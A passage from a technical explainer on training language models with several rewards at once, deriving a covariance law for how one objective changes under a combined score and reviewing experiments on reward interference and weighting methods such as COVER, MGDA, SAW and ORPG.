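where the average in Z is over completions from π. The step tilts the policy towards completions with high scores. With η = 0.1, a completion that scores 1 gains about 10.5% in probability relative to one that scores 0.

For small η, exp(η s) is approximately 1 + η s. Its average Z is therefore approximately 1 + ηV, where V is the average score on this prompt, and 1/Z is approximately 1 − ηV. Multiplying these out and leaving the terms in η² aside gives

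π⁺(y) ≈ π(y) · (1 + η (s(y) − V))

A completion gains probability if it scores above average and loses probability if it scores below average. To get the new value of objective m, multiply each side by r_m(y) and add up over all completions:

V_m(π⁺) ≈ V_m(π) + η (E[r_m s] − V_m V)

The last bracket is the definition of a covariance, so

V_m(π⁺) − V_m(π) = η Cov(r_m, s) + O(η²)

where O(η²) stands for an error that shrinks at least as fast as η². This is the covariance law. Over many prompts, the change in the objective is η times the average of the prompts' covariances.

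The law also applies to the score s itself, which rises by about η Var(s) unless every completion scores the same. Var(s) is the weighted sum of the rewards' covariances with s, so at least one objective with a positive weight must rise, but others may fall. Lu and Jiang call it cross-objective interference when training on a combined score improves some objectives while another declines from its peak. A negative covariance with s is one way such a decline can start.

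Biologists have long used the same relation. As *The Price equation program* (2018) explains, if natural selection changes how common each type of organism is, but not the types themselves, the average of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and fitness. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, applies the equation to learning algorithms. In the present setting, completions are the types, and the relative fitness of a completion is f(y) = exp(η s(y))/Z, the factor that multiplies its probability. Since f averages 1,

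V_m(π⁺) − V_m(π) = Cov(r_m, f)

This version is exact for a step of any size. The covariance law approximates it for small steps, where f is close to 1 + η(s − V).

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a prompt that has only two completions. One is good for objective m and the other is bad, but the score ranks the bad one higher. If p is the probability of the bad completion, the covariance is

Cov(r_m, s) = p(1 − p)(r_good − r_bad)(s_good − s_bad)

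which is negative for every p between 0 and 1. Each step raises the log-odds of the bad completion, log(p/(1 − p)), by η(s_bad − s_good). If the score favours it by 0.2 and η is 1, p goes from 10% to 50% in 11 steps and reaches 90% after 22. For rewards of 1 and 0, the covariance is −0.018 at the start, −0.05 in the middle and −0.018 again at the end. A covariance close to zero can therefore mean that an objective is safe, or that training has already ruined it.

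### Choosing weights that raise both objectives

For a weighted sum, the covariance with the score splits into one term for each reward:

Cov(r_m, s) = w_1 Cov(r_m, r_1) + … + w_M Cov(r_m, r_M)

One of these terms is w_m Var(r_m), which is never negative and corresponds to the squared gradient length in the formula for a gradient step. A reward's own weight raises its objective, while the other weights raise or lower it depending on the covariance between their rewards and this one.

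Suppose that, over the completions to one prompt, accuracy has a variance of 0.20 and a covariance of −0.10 with brevity. With weight w_1 on accuracy and 1 − w_1 on brevity, the covariance of accuracy with the score is

0.20 w_1 − 0.10 (1 − w_1) = 0.30 w_1 − 0.10

At equal weights this is 0.05, so accuracy rises even though the more accurate completions tend to be longer. Accuracy falls when its weight is below one third. If brevity has a variance of 0.15, the two objectives change with the weights as follows:

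| Weight on accuracy, w_1 | Covariance of accuracy with s | Covariance of brevity with s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.025 | 0.088 |
| 0.33 | 0.000 | 0.067 |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 0.60 | 0.080 | 0.000 |
| 0.70 | 0.110 | −0.025 |

Both objectives rise for any weight on accuracy between 1/3 and 3/5. In general, if two rewards have a negative covariance c, a small KL step raises both objectives when w_1/w_2 lies between |c|/Var(r_1) and Var(r_2)/|c|. Such weights exist unless the correlation is exactly −1. With more than two rewards, some non-negative weights raise every objective on a given prompt, with one exception. No such weights exist if a weighted sum of the rewards, with non-negative weights that are not all zero, is the same for every completion.

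A policy whose rewards are negatively correlated is sometimes also on the Pareto front. Suppose a model can only answer fully, for rewards of (1, 0), or refuse, for rewards of (0, 1). The correlation is then −1, and equal weights give both completions the same total. Every mixture of the two is already on the Pareto front, so no step can raise both objectives.

The range of weights that improves both objectives can be narrow. In the coding example, where the correlation is −0.87, both objectives rise only when the weight on tests is between about 0.46 and 0.53, if the four programs are equally likely. Equal weights fall inside this range because program B does well on both rewards. With weights of 0.8 on tests and 0.2 on brevity, brevity starts to fall because its covariance with the weighted score is −0.033.

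### A case where all three definitions matter

Suppose a prompt has three completions. The first earns both rewards, the second earns only r_1, and the third earns only r_2.

| Completion | Probability | r_1 | r_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

There is no Pareto conflict, because always writing the first completion is best on both objectives. V_1 and V_2 are both 0.8, and the two rewards occur together with probability 0.6, so the covariance of the rewards is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.04. If the developer trains on r_2 alone, the score s equals r_2, and objective 1 conflicts with s.

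The gradients give the opposite answer. In a softmax table, a model with one separate logit for each completion, each derivative is again the completion's probability times its advantage, so

∇V_1 = (0.12, 0.04, −0.16) and ∇V_2 = (0.12, −0.16, 0.04)

Their inner product is 0.0144 − 0.0064 − 0.0064 = +0.0016. It is small, but positive, so there is no gradient conflict.

Both calculations are correct, but for different steps on r_2. The next table compares a KL step with η = 0.1 and a plain gradient step with α = 0.4, which raise V_2 by nearly the same amount.

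| | Start | After the KL step | After the gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of completion 1 | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.617 |
| Probability of completion 2 | 0.200 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Probability of completion 3 | 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.199 |
| V_1 | 0.800 | 0.796 | 0.801 |
| V_2 | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.816 |

Only the third completion fails on r_1, so V_1 falls whenever that completion becomes more likely. The KL step multiplies the probabilities of the first and third completions by the same factor, because both earn r_2. The gradient step raises the first completion's logit three times as much as the third's, because the first is three times as likely. This shifts so much probability to the first completion that the third becomes less likely, even though it also earns r_2.

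The difference is visible in the two formulas. Writing d_m(y) for r_m(y) − V_m,

Cov(r_1, r_2) = the sum over y of π(y) d_1(y) d_2(y)

⟨∇V_1, ∇V_2⟩ = the sum over y of π(y)² d_1(y) d_2(y)

Squaring the probabilities gives common completions more influence. If the second and third completions remain equally likely, the gradients stop conflicting once the first completion's probability exceeds 1/√3, or about 58%, but the covariance stays negative until that probability reaches 100%.

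The covariance can also be positive when the inner product of the gradients is negative. Suppose one completion has probability 0.5 and earns only r_1, while ten others have probability 0.05 each, five earning both rewards and five earning neither. The covariance is 0.0625 and the inner product is −0.011, so a KL step on either reward raises both objectives, but a gradient step on either lowers the other.

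The length of an ordinary gradient step is measured by the change in the parameters, whereas the length of a KL step is measured by the change in the policy. The natural gradient also accounts for the change in the policy, by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix F, which describes how strongly the policy responds to each change in the parameters. In a softmax table, a natural gradient step adds η(s(y) − V) to each logit. This multiplies each probability by exp(η s(y)) and rescales, which is exactly the KL step. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) writes the update in this form for problems with several steps. An ordinary gradient step instead adds an amount proportional to π(y)(s(y) − V), as *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) derives. *Elementary Analysis of Policy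 Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that this also tilts the policy exponentially, but with an extra factor π(y) in the exponent.

Frank describes this difference in general terms, as the same force producing different movements under different metrics, or ways of measuring distance. Here the force is the pull towards a higher score. Whether two objectives conflict during training therefore depends on the kind of step as well as on the rewards and the policy. In a real language model, completions share parameters, so the inner product also depends on how those parameters affect the logits, and its sign can't be determined from the softmax table alone.

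### Clipped training

PPO and GRPO don't take either of these steps exactly, partly because clipping sets the gradients of some tokens to zero. Lu and Jiang therefore use natural gradient steps to extend the covariance law to clipped training.

The extension starts from the margin, the rate at which an objective would rise without clipping. This is the inner product of the objective's gradient and the update direction, including any KL penalty or entropy bonus. Clipping removes part of the update. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the loss can be no larger than the product of two lengths:

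margin with clipping ≥ margin without clipping − ‖gradient of the objective‖ · ‖removed part‖

If the margin is 0.05 and the objective's gradient has length 0.4, clipping can remove a part of length up to 0.125 without making the margin negative. Both lengths use the metric from F. As long as the margin stays above zero, a small enough step still raises the objective.

The same calculation is simpler in the coding example, where brevity has a covariance of 0.0038 with the score under equal weights. This covariance is the sum of four terms, one for each program. Each term is a quarter of the product of the program's deviations from the mean on brevity and on score.

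| Program | Contribution to the covariance of brevity with s |
|---|---|
| A | 0.0038 |
| B | 0.0028 |
| C | 0.0000 |
| D | −0.0028 |

If clipping removes every token of B, the total falls to 0.0009 and brevity still rises. If it removes both A and B, the total is −0.0028 and brevity falls. Clipping only D would help brevity. (This ignores the small changes in the other programs' probability ratios.)

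As the last example shows, an objective can keep rising even when the removed part is too large for the guarantee, because the bound describes the worst case. The removed part tends to be large when many tokens have moved past the clipping margin, especially if their advantages are large. Lu and Jiang suggest controlling its size through the learning rate or reward normalisation. On the first step of each fresh batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping removes nothing.

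Their theorem assumes that F has an inverse. This is false even for a softmax table, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the policy unchanged. In the table this is harmless, since all valid natural gradient directions change the policy in the same way. The gap between natural gradients and ordinary training is more serious. Developers usually train with AdamW, which adds momentum and rescales the update for each parameter. *CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that AdamW can change the direction of a combined gradient. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise limits its first-order result to the gradient before the shared penalty and the optimiser act on it.

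Evidence on a related law suggests that this gap matters. In theory, the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage determines how the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, changes between training steps. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared these covariances with measured changes in entropy and found generally weak rank correlations. The suggested explanation is that the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used a different optimiser. This is a hypothesis, and noise could also weaken the correlations, but the covariance law for objectives relies on a similar simplification.

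### From one step to a training run

The law uses the covariance within each prompt, averaged over prompts. Pooling completions across prompts can give the wrong sign, because easy prompts tend to get answers that are both correct and short. Suppose accuracy and brevity both average 0.8 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the other half, and their covariance within every prompt is −0.03. The pooled covariance is then +0.06.

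An average can also hide losses on particular prompts. If the covariance of accuracy with the score is 0.05 on 70% of prompts and −0.04 on the other 30%, the average is 0.023, so accuracy rises overall but falls on that 30%.

GRPO's division by σ_s changes how much each prompt counts, so it can change the direction of the combined gradient, as *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. In the example, suppose σ_s is 0.5 on the first group of prompts and 0.1 on the second. Dividing each covariance by σ_s gives 0.1 and −0.4, which average −0.05 over all the prompts. A KL step on the normalised scores would therefore lower accuracy, although one on the raw scores would raise it.

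The covariance also changes as the policy moves. Suppose a model starts by writing useless, rambling text 80% of the time, a long correct solution 10% of the time and a short wrong guess 10% of the time. The weights are 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on brevity, so the three completions score 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Only the long solution is accurate, which makes the covariance of accuracy with the score simple:

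Cov(r_1, s) = π(long solution) · (0.4 − V)

At the start, V is 0.10 and the covariance is +0.03. The solution and the guess both become more common and the rambling text less common, so accuracy and brevity both rise. As guesses become more common, V passes 0.4, and the long solution becomes a below-average completion. The covariance then turns negative, although neither the rewards nor the weights have changed.

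With KL steps of η = 0.1, accuracy rises from 10% to a peak of 21% after about 46 steps and then falls to about 2% by step 200. A developer who checked the covariance only at the start would have expected accuracy to improve. The sign of a gradient inner product also describes only the effect of small steps from the current policy. For example, in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one set of preferences and then another, and found that the earlier preferences often changed even though the two gradients were nearly perpendicular.

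## Experiments on interference and on methods meant to prevent it

The covariance law explains how an objective can start to decline, but not how often this happens in real training runs. Lu and Jiang measured this by training language models on two or three rewards at once and comparing nine ways of combining them. They published the study in February 2026 and later revised it, adding datasets and models and drawing more cautious conclusions.

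### Rewards and the definition of interference

Most runs use MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, with three rewards that are each 0 or 1. A completion earns the accuracy reward if its final answer matches the reference. It earns the clarity reward if it puts a final answer in a box and shows its steps, as measured by at least two list items or two words such as "first" and "then". It earns the brevity reward if it has fewer tokens than the average of all completions sampled so far in that run. Runs on the other datasets combine the same brevity reward with different rewards.

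| Dataset | Task | Rewards besides brevity |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check | Share of instructions followed; helpfulness, measured as word count up to 150 |
| GSM8K | School maths | Accuracy; clarity |
| MBPP | Write short Python programs | Passing all tests |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Answer safety-related prompts | Harmlessness; helpfulness, measured as word count up to 120 |
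| XSum | Summarise news articles | Coverage and faithfulness, both measured by word overlap with a reference summary |

Only the harmlessness reward uses a neural network, a classifier for toxic language. The other rewards are rules, because Lu and Jiang wanted to avoid the noise that scoring errors in learned reward models would add. This makes the results easier to interpret, but some of the rules are poor measures of the qualities they are named after. For example, an answer of 150 irrelevant words gets the full score for helpfulness. The harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training because the classifier detects toxic wording, not dangerous advice, so these runs hardly test the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

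The revised study counts an objective's fall from its peak as interference if the fall exceeds both 15% of the range the objective covered during the run and a noise floor based on its typical change between steps, and if another objective improves after that peak. The study uses 15% because it lies in a gap in its own data. Training on accuracy alone lost at most 11% of the range, while the comparable runs with three rewards lost between 23% and 45%. The definition also includes small falls in runs where little changed. For example, one method meets it on one model with a fall of 0.04 in accuracy and almost no change in anything else.

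### How often objectives declined

Lu and Jiang first trained with REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient method without clipping. They trained three small models with each of ten methods, the nine existing ones and their own, and 19 of these 30 runs showed interference on MATH-500. All but one of the 19 used two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Clipping is not the cause, since the results were similar with GRPO, which uses it. With GRPO, 20 of 30 runs showed interference, 19 of them on the same two models.

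To find out how much the other rewards reduced accuracy, they also trained the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B on each reward alone. The drop in the table is the highest accuracy during training minus the final accuracy.

| Trained on | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Final clarity | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.020 | – | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
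| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Brevity only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

The peak is the best of many noisy evaluations, so accuracy would probably drop from it even if the model didn't get worse. The drop of 0.059 with accuracy alone gives an idea of how much, and the drop with equal weights is more than twice that. Most of the harm from equal weights came late in training. Between steps 20 and 40, accuracy averaged 0.465 with equal weights and 0.506 with accuracy alone, a gap of 0.041 that grew to 0.176 by the end of the 315 steps.

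Equal weights still left this model far more accurate than before training. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 1.5B started at a higher accuracy, 0.48, and peaked between 0.53 and 0.58. Under every method but one, it then fell to between 0.38 and 0.46, and its answers shrank from 530 tokens to between 90 and 340.

Some larger models also got worse. Qwen2.5 7B fell from an early peak of 0.67 to 0.51. Among instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter models, the one from the Llama family fell from 0.50 at the start to 0.38, and the one from the Ministral family fell from 0.74 to 0.51. All of them ended up writing answers of about 100 tokens. Qwen3 8B improved on all three rewards, raising its accuracy on MATH-500 from 0.31 to 0.80 while cutting its answers from about 1,900 tokens to about 650. The smaller Qwen3 1.7B also mostly improved on them.

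Model family alone doesn't determine whether accuracy improves, though. Qwen3 4B lost accuracy in the run by Yuan and colleagues described earlier, which used rewards for accuracy, format and length. Both Qwen3 models that improved in Lu and Jiang's tests were base models, which can often gain a lot of accuracy from almost any training on correct answers.

### Warning signs that failed

Gradient conflict would not have predicted these declines. Lu and Jiang measured the cosine of the angle between the objectives' gradients throughout training on three models. The cosines were mostly zero or above and moved towards zero, including on models whose accuracy fell. But a measured cosine near zero is only weak evidence that the objectives don't conflict, because noise in the gradient estimates also moves it towards zero.

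The covariance law did better but still not well. On IFEval, the word-count reward for helpfulness declined with equal weights, and its covariance with the score was negative on 42% of prompts. The covariance was also larger when learning was faster. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 in the first 35 steps, and its covariance averaged 0.057 during that rise and 0.009 afterwards.

The law missed the most important case. On MATH-500, the covariance for accuracy usually stayed between 0.05 and 0.16, so accuracy should have kept rising when it was in fact falling. It also missed two other declines:

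- On MBPP, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 with a positive average covariance.
- On XSum, coverage collapsed from 0.241 to 0.054, again with a positive average covariance, as summaries shrank to about 4 tokens. Faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794 in the same run. It measures what share of the summary's words match the reference, and a summary of four safe words can do very well on that.

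The theorem describes one small KL step and the objectives on the training prompts, whereas the runs used thousands of sampled completions, an ordinary optimiser and separate test problems, so these failures don't contradict it. One plausible explanation is that what the model learns on easy prompts also changes its answers to hard ones. Suppose half the prompts are easy, and on these the short answers tend to be right, with a covariance of 0.06 between accuracy and score. On the other half, all 16 sampled answers are wrong, so accuracy doesn't vary and the covariance is zero. The average is 0.03, which predicts that accuracy will rise. But both halves teach the model to write less, and because the same parameters produce every answer, it may become even less likely to solve the hard problems, an effect that covariances within each prompt can't measure.

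### A pass mark that keeps falling

The design of the brevity reward explains much of how far the answers shrank. Its threshold for passing is the average length of everything the model has written during training, so the threshold falls as the answers get shorter. If a model averages 500 tokens for 100 steps and 300 from then on, the threshold is 400 at step 200 and 340 at step 500. As it approaches 300, more of the model's ordinary answers fail, until about half do. No length stays short enough permanently, so the model can always gain reward by writing less.

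This also means that the brevity reward for a given completion can change during training, so it isn't a fixed reward in the sense used so far. The same 200-token answer can pass at step 50 and fail at step 300. Brevity scores can't be compared between runs, because each run's answers are judged against that run's own past average. Before the first step there is no average and every answer passes, so the brevity score starts at its maximum.

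On IFEval, helpfulness rewards longer answers and brevity rewards shorter ones, yet a run with fixed weights of 0.55 on helpfulness, 0.25 on following instructions and 0.20 on brevity ended at 0.993 for helpfulness and 0.957 for brevity. A model can achieve this by first writing very long answers and then settling just above 150 words. With equal weights, the same model ended lower on both, at 0.715 and 0.904. Because the pass mark moves, the two runs had different objectives. If the rewards were fixed, the lower scores would be a sign of poor optimisation, since the equally weighted run's gain in following instructions (0.693 against 0.612) was too small to make up for them in an equally weighted sum.

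Even when the length limit is fixed and can't fall during training, answers can become much shorter than required and accuracy can drop. Fang and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B on correctness and a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before this training, the model averaged 65.6% accuracy across five maths benchmarks and 3,165 tokens per answer. GRPO on the combined rewards cut the average answer to 1,568 tokens, far below the limit, and accuracy fell to 60.7%. The two other methods they compared, including GDPO, also ended between 59% and 61%.

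Some of the clash between accuracy and brevity is therefore real, because a small model often can't work through a hard problem in 113 tokens. But the loss of accuracy is large only when answers must be extremely brief or when brief wrong answers earn credit. In the experiment by Li, Woo and colleagues described earlier, most of the loss disappeared once wrong answers could no longer earn the brevity reward. Lu and Jiang's experiments show that equal weights can ruin an objective without any visible gradient conflict, but they are less useful for estimating how often this would happen with two sensible rewards.

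### Raising a weight when its covariance is low

Lu and Jiang's own remedy, COVER, watches the covariances during training. For each reward, it computes the covariance with the clipped advantage within each group of completions, averages over the prompts in the batch and smooths the result over time. If the smoothed value c_m is below a target c_m*, the weight rises:

log w_m ← log w_m + 0.05 · max(0, c_m* − c_m)

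A shortfall of 0.1 raises a weight by about 0.5% per step, or 65% over 100 steps. Weights never fall, but a reward can lose relative influence when the other weights rise. The method needs no extra gradients because the trainer already has the rewards and advantages.

The idea follows directly from the covariance law, since a reward's own weight raises its covariance with the score. It also has the same limitation as the law. With the standard target of 0.15 for accuracy, the covariance was usually high enough already, and COVER did not help on MATH-500. Over three seeds it ended at 0.353, compared with 0.359 for equal weights. Lu and Jiang then tried other targets in separate runs.

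| Target for accuracy | Accuracy's final share of the weights | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Brevity | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.10 | 34% | 0.352 | 0.158 | 0.968 | 108 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

When the target was 0.20 or higher, the covariance never reached it, so COVER kept raising the weight on accuracy slowly, at every step, and acted more like a schedule than a controller. The gain came with longer answers. A fixed weight on accuracy, such as 60%, might do just as well, but the study doesn't include that comparison for MATH-500.

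On IFEval, COVER scored 0.714 for following instructions, compared with 0.676 when its own average weights were held fixed. Lu and Jiang take this as a sign that the timing of the weight changes matters. But equal weights scored 0.693 with a standard deviation of 0.039, so COVER's advantage over this simplest method is within the noise.

The best target also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5 7B, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, while 0.20 lowered it to 0.276. Results at this size varied widely between seeds (the standard deviation for equal weights was 0.212), and only the 0.10 target gave a reliable improvement.

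COVER can slow a gradual decline but not stop a sudden one. On MBPP, it reduced the drop in passing programs from 0.141 to 0.090, and brevity ended at 0.720 instead of 0.864. On XSum, coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps. By then its weight had only risen from 33% to 35% of the total, and coverage finished at 0.053, the same as without COVER. More weight can't help much after a collapse, because if all the sampled summaries are four words long, they earn almost the same coverage and training has no differences to learn from.

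The first version of the study called the update rule Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA) and used slightly different targets. It tested three models on MATH-500 and concluded that CTWA "effectively mitigates" interference and gives the most balanced results. The revised version no longer supports that conclusion. It finds that COVER matches equal weights on every model in the GRPO tests, and describes the gains as a trade of brevity for accuracy rather than an improvement on every objective.

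Lu and Jiang also tried penalizing the size of the logits, a method researchers had proposed for networks that learn easy features at the expense of harder ones. At every penalty strength they tested, the model ended up choosing tokens uniformly at random, even when accuracy was the only reward. The weakest penalty made the gradient norm about 2,500 times what it was in ordinary training, so a far weaker one might behave differently.

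### Other ways to set the weights

The remaining methods set the weights based on the gradients, the shortfalls or explicit floors. All were tested on IFEval with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B, and their results were very different.

| Method | Helpfulness (word count) | Following instructions | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Dynamic weighting | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.899 |
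| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |
| Lagrangian | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 |
| Tchebycheff | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| PAMA | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 |

MGDA, the Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm, looks for an update that helps every objective. It uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which has a non-negative inner product with each of them. For the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 3), the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the update is (0.9, 0.3). Its inner product with each gradient is 0.9, so a small step raises both objectives by the same amount. A weakness of MGDA is that the shortest gradient gets the largest weight, as in this example, so an objective with little left to gain can dominate the update and make it very small.

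With exact gradients and small enough steps, MGDA would never lower an objective. That guarantee does not hold with sampled gradients, and on IFEval the model followed fewer instructions than with equal weights. Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO) addresses the problem of short gradients by rescaling the gradients before solving the same kind of optimization problem. For the two gradients above, its update would point midway between them. Lu and Jiang did not include GAPO in their comparison.

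PAMA (Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment) adapts the shortest-average idea to language models and modifies the objective so that the weights take little computation. The instruction-tuned model didn't lose much accuracy under PAMA, but only because training hardly changed it. With GRPO, the base model never learned to solve the problems under PAMA, and on IFEval it produced answers of the maximum length.

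Three methods from multi-task learning are designed to balance progress across objectives. GradNorm adjusts the weights so that objectives that have fallen behind get larger weighted gradients. Nash-MTL treats the choice of update as a bargaining problem and gives more weight to the objectives that the joint update helps least. FAMO aims to improve all objectives at the same relative rate. None of them beat equal weights at instruction following.

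The revised study uses a smooth version of Tchebycheff scalarization. At each step, an objective's log-weight grows by 0.1 times its shortfall, which is its distance from the best value seen so far. If one objective's shortfall stays 0.5 larger than another's, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of about 150 in 100 steps, so training can end up optimizing only one objective. On MATH-500 with GRPO, this method kept accuracy higher on the two Qwen2.5 models but made answers longer and less clear. On IFEval, the model collapsed to single-token answers. Helpfulness then had the largest shortfall, but raising its weight could not help because the model no longer wrote longer answers. In the first version of the study, unsmoothed Tchebycheff scalarization had already led to collapse on MATH-500 with REINFORCE.

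Lagrangian training had the clearest priorities. On IFEval, its main goal was instruction following, with floors of 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.85 for brevity. It got the best result on its main goal and met the helpfulness floor, but missed the brevity floor by a wide margin. The multipliers start at zero and grow at each step by 0.01 times the shortfall, so a shortfall of 0.27 takes about 370 steps to raise a multiplier to 1, the weight of the main goal. Raising them faster might have met the brevity floor, but with more risk of the oscillations described earlier. On MATH-500, with floors of 0.9 for clarity and brevity, Lagrangian training again kept accuracy higher and wrote longer answers. The brevity floor is hard to keep meeting there, because a model whose answers stay the same length will eventually miss it.

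### Dynamic and stage-aware weighting in other tests

Dynamic weighting, proposed by Lu, Wang and colleagues along with the method that rewards new points on the Pareto front, gives more weight to objectives whose gradients agree with the overall direction. An objective that opposes the others therefore loses weight, which seems unlikely to protect it. On MATH-500, dynamic weighting reached a final accuracy of 0.361, essentially the same as equal weights.

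He et al. independently tested the method on the tool-calling task. Compared with plain GRPO, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.4% but lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's from 36.3% to 35.6%. A training step took 180 seconds instead of 69 for the smaller model and 344 instead of 119 for the larger one, because the method runs a separate backward pass for each reward.

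Their alternative, stage-aware weighting (SAW), is based on the observation that models learn some rewards sooner than others. In tool calling, the format reward started to rise quickly only after correctness had levelled off, at 25 to 30 steps. Once almost all completions earn the same correctness reward, the remaining differences in that reward are mostly noise. SAW therefore sets each weight in proportion to the reward's coefficient of variation (its batch standard deviation divided by its batch mean).

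For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate p, that coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). It is 3 when 10% of completions pass, 1 when half do and 0.33 when 90% do, so the reward with the lowest pass rate gets the most weight. At the final MATH-500 pass rates under equal weights (0.36 for accuracy, 0.99 for clarity and 0.97 for brevity), SAW would put about 83% of the weight on accuracy, more than COVER reached with its highest target. This might reduce the loss of accuracy, but He and colleagues tested SAW on only two tasks with two rewards each, and one reward did not ruin the other in either task.

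The gains were modest. On tool calling, SAW raised GRPO's accuracy by 1.0 percentage point for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger one. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised quality from 8.71 to 9.15 out of 10 and conciseness from 9.49 to 9.65, as scored by the same language model that supplied the rewards. SAW adds less than 3% to the time per step, so even a small gain could be worthwhile.

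A practical flaw of the coefficient is that it depends on where a reward's zero is. The correctness reward for tool calls can be negative, so He and colleagues first shift it to positive values, which raises the mean and lowers the coefficient. A learned reward has an arbitrary zero, so its weight would be arbitrary too. A reward that responses almost always fail for a bad reason, such as a broken test, would also get a very large weight.

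### Coordinating gradients that already agree

If gradients rarely conflict, methods that only resolve conflicts rarely change the update. Objective-wise Reconciled Policy Gradient (ORPG), from Fang and colleagues, also changes the update when two gradients agree. It computes a clipped objective and a gradient for each reward. If the inner product of the gradients is positive, ORPG moves their sum towards a version in which the longer gradient dominates less. For gradients with lengths 4 and 1, the contributions in that version have a ratio of 2 to 1. The update moves further towards that version the more closely the gradients agree, but it keeps the length of the plain sum.

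When the gradients conflict, ORPG removes the part of each that opposes the other. If one objective has priority, it changes only the gradient of the other:

g_2 ← g_2 − (⟨g_1, g_2⟩ / ‖g_1‖²) g_1

The new g_2 is perpendicular to g_1, so to first order, a step along it leaves the main objective alone.

Unlike Lu and Jiang, Fang and colleagues used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained Qwen3 4B for 100 steps and tested it on three sets of prompts.

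| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the combined reward | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| Separate gradients, plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| Separate gradients, conflict removal only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Separate gradients, coordination only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| ORPG (both) | 5.589 | 6.904 |

Nearly all of the improvement over the plain sum came from steps where the gradients agreed. The gradient cosine was positive for most of training, and the runs without coordination had no recorded conflicts. Lu and Jiang also found that gradient conflict is rare, using very different rewards. These results suggest that the relative length of the gradients matters more than their angle.

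These scores come from the reward models that supplied the training signal, so a higher score could partly reflect flaws in those models. The comparison was also made after only 100 steps, so it may measure how fast each method learns rather than its final performance.

In the maths test with the 4,000-token limit, ORPG raised accuracy from 65.6% to 66.7% and cut the average answer from 3,165 tokens to 2,554. Equal weights usually failed to do both, although GRPO's answers were much shorter. For the length reward, ORPG compares only correct answers, which probably explains part of the result. Even without conflict removal, its accuracy was 65.5%, almost the same as before training.

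### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Another way to avoid interference during training is to train a separate policy on each reward and combine the policies afterwards, as Liang, Zhong and colleagues propose in the GDPO work discussed earlier. However, the combined policy may not keep what each separate policy learned.

In an ideal case, combining policies gives exactly the same result as combining rewards. With a KL penalty, the best policy for reward m alone is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r_m(y)/β). Raise each of these policies to the power w_m, with weights that sum to 1, and multiply them together:

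π_1(y)^{w_1} · … · π_M(y)^{w_M} ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/β)

Mixing in this way gives the best policy for the weighted sum s, so it doesn't change which trade-offs are available. It can improve on training on the sum only where that training would have gone wrong, for example by stalling or by forgetting one skill while learning another. It also lets a developer change the weights without retraining.

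The equation holds for whole completions, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Multiplying the policies' next-token probabilities and rescaling at each step generally gives a different distribution. The mixture can also be spoiled by a fault in one policy. Lu and Jiang's model trained on brevity alone wrote two tokens per answer and solved nothing. Because the policies' probabilities are multiplied, a policy that gives long answers almost no probability nearly rules them out. A developer would need to train such a policy with a stronger KL penalty, or a better brevity reward, before mixing it with an accurate one.

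## The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition and policy training

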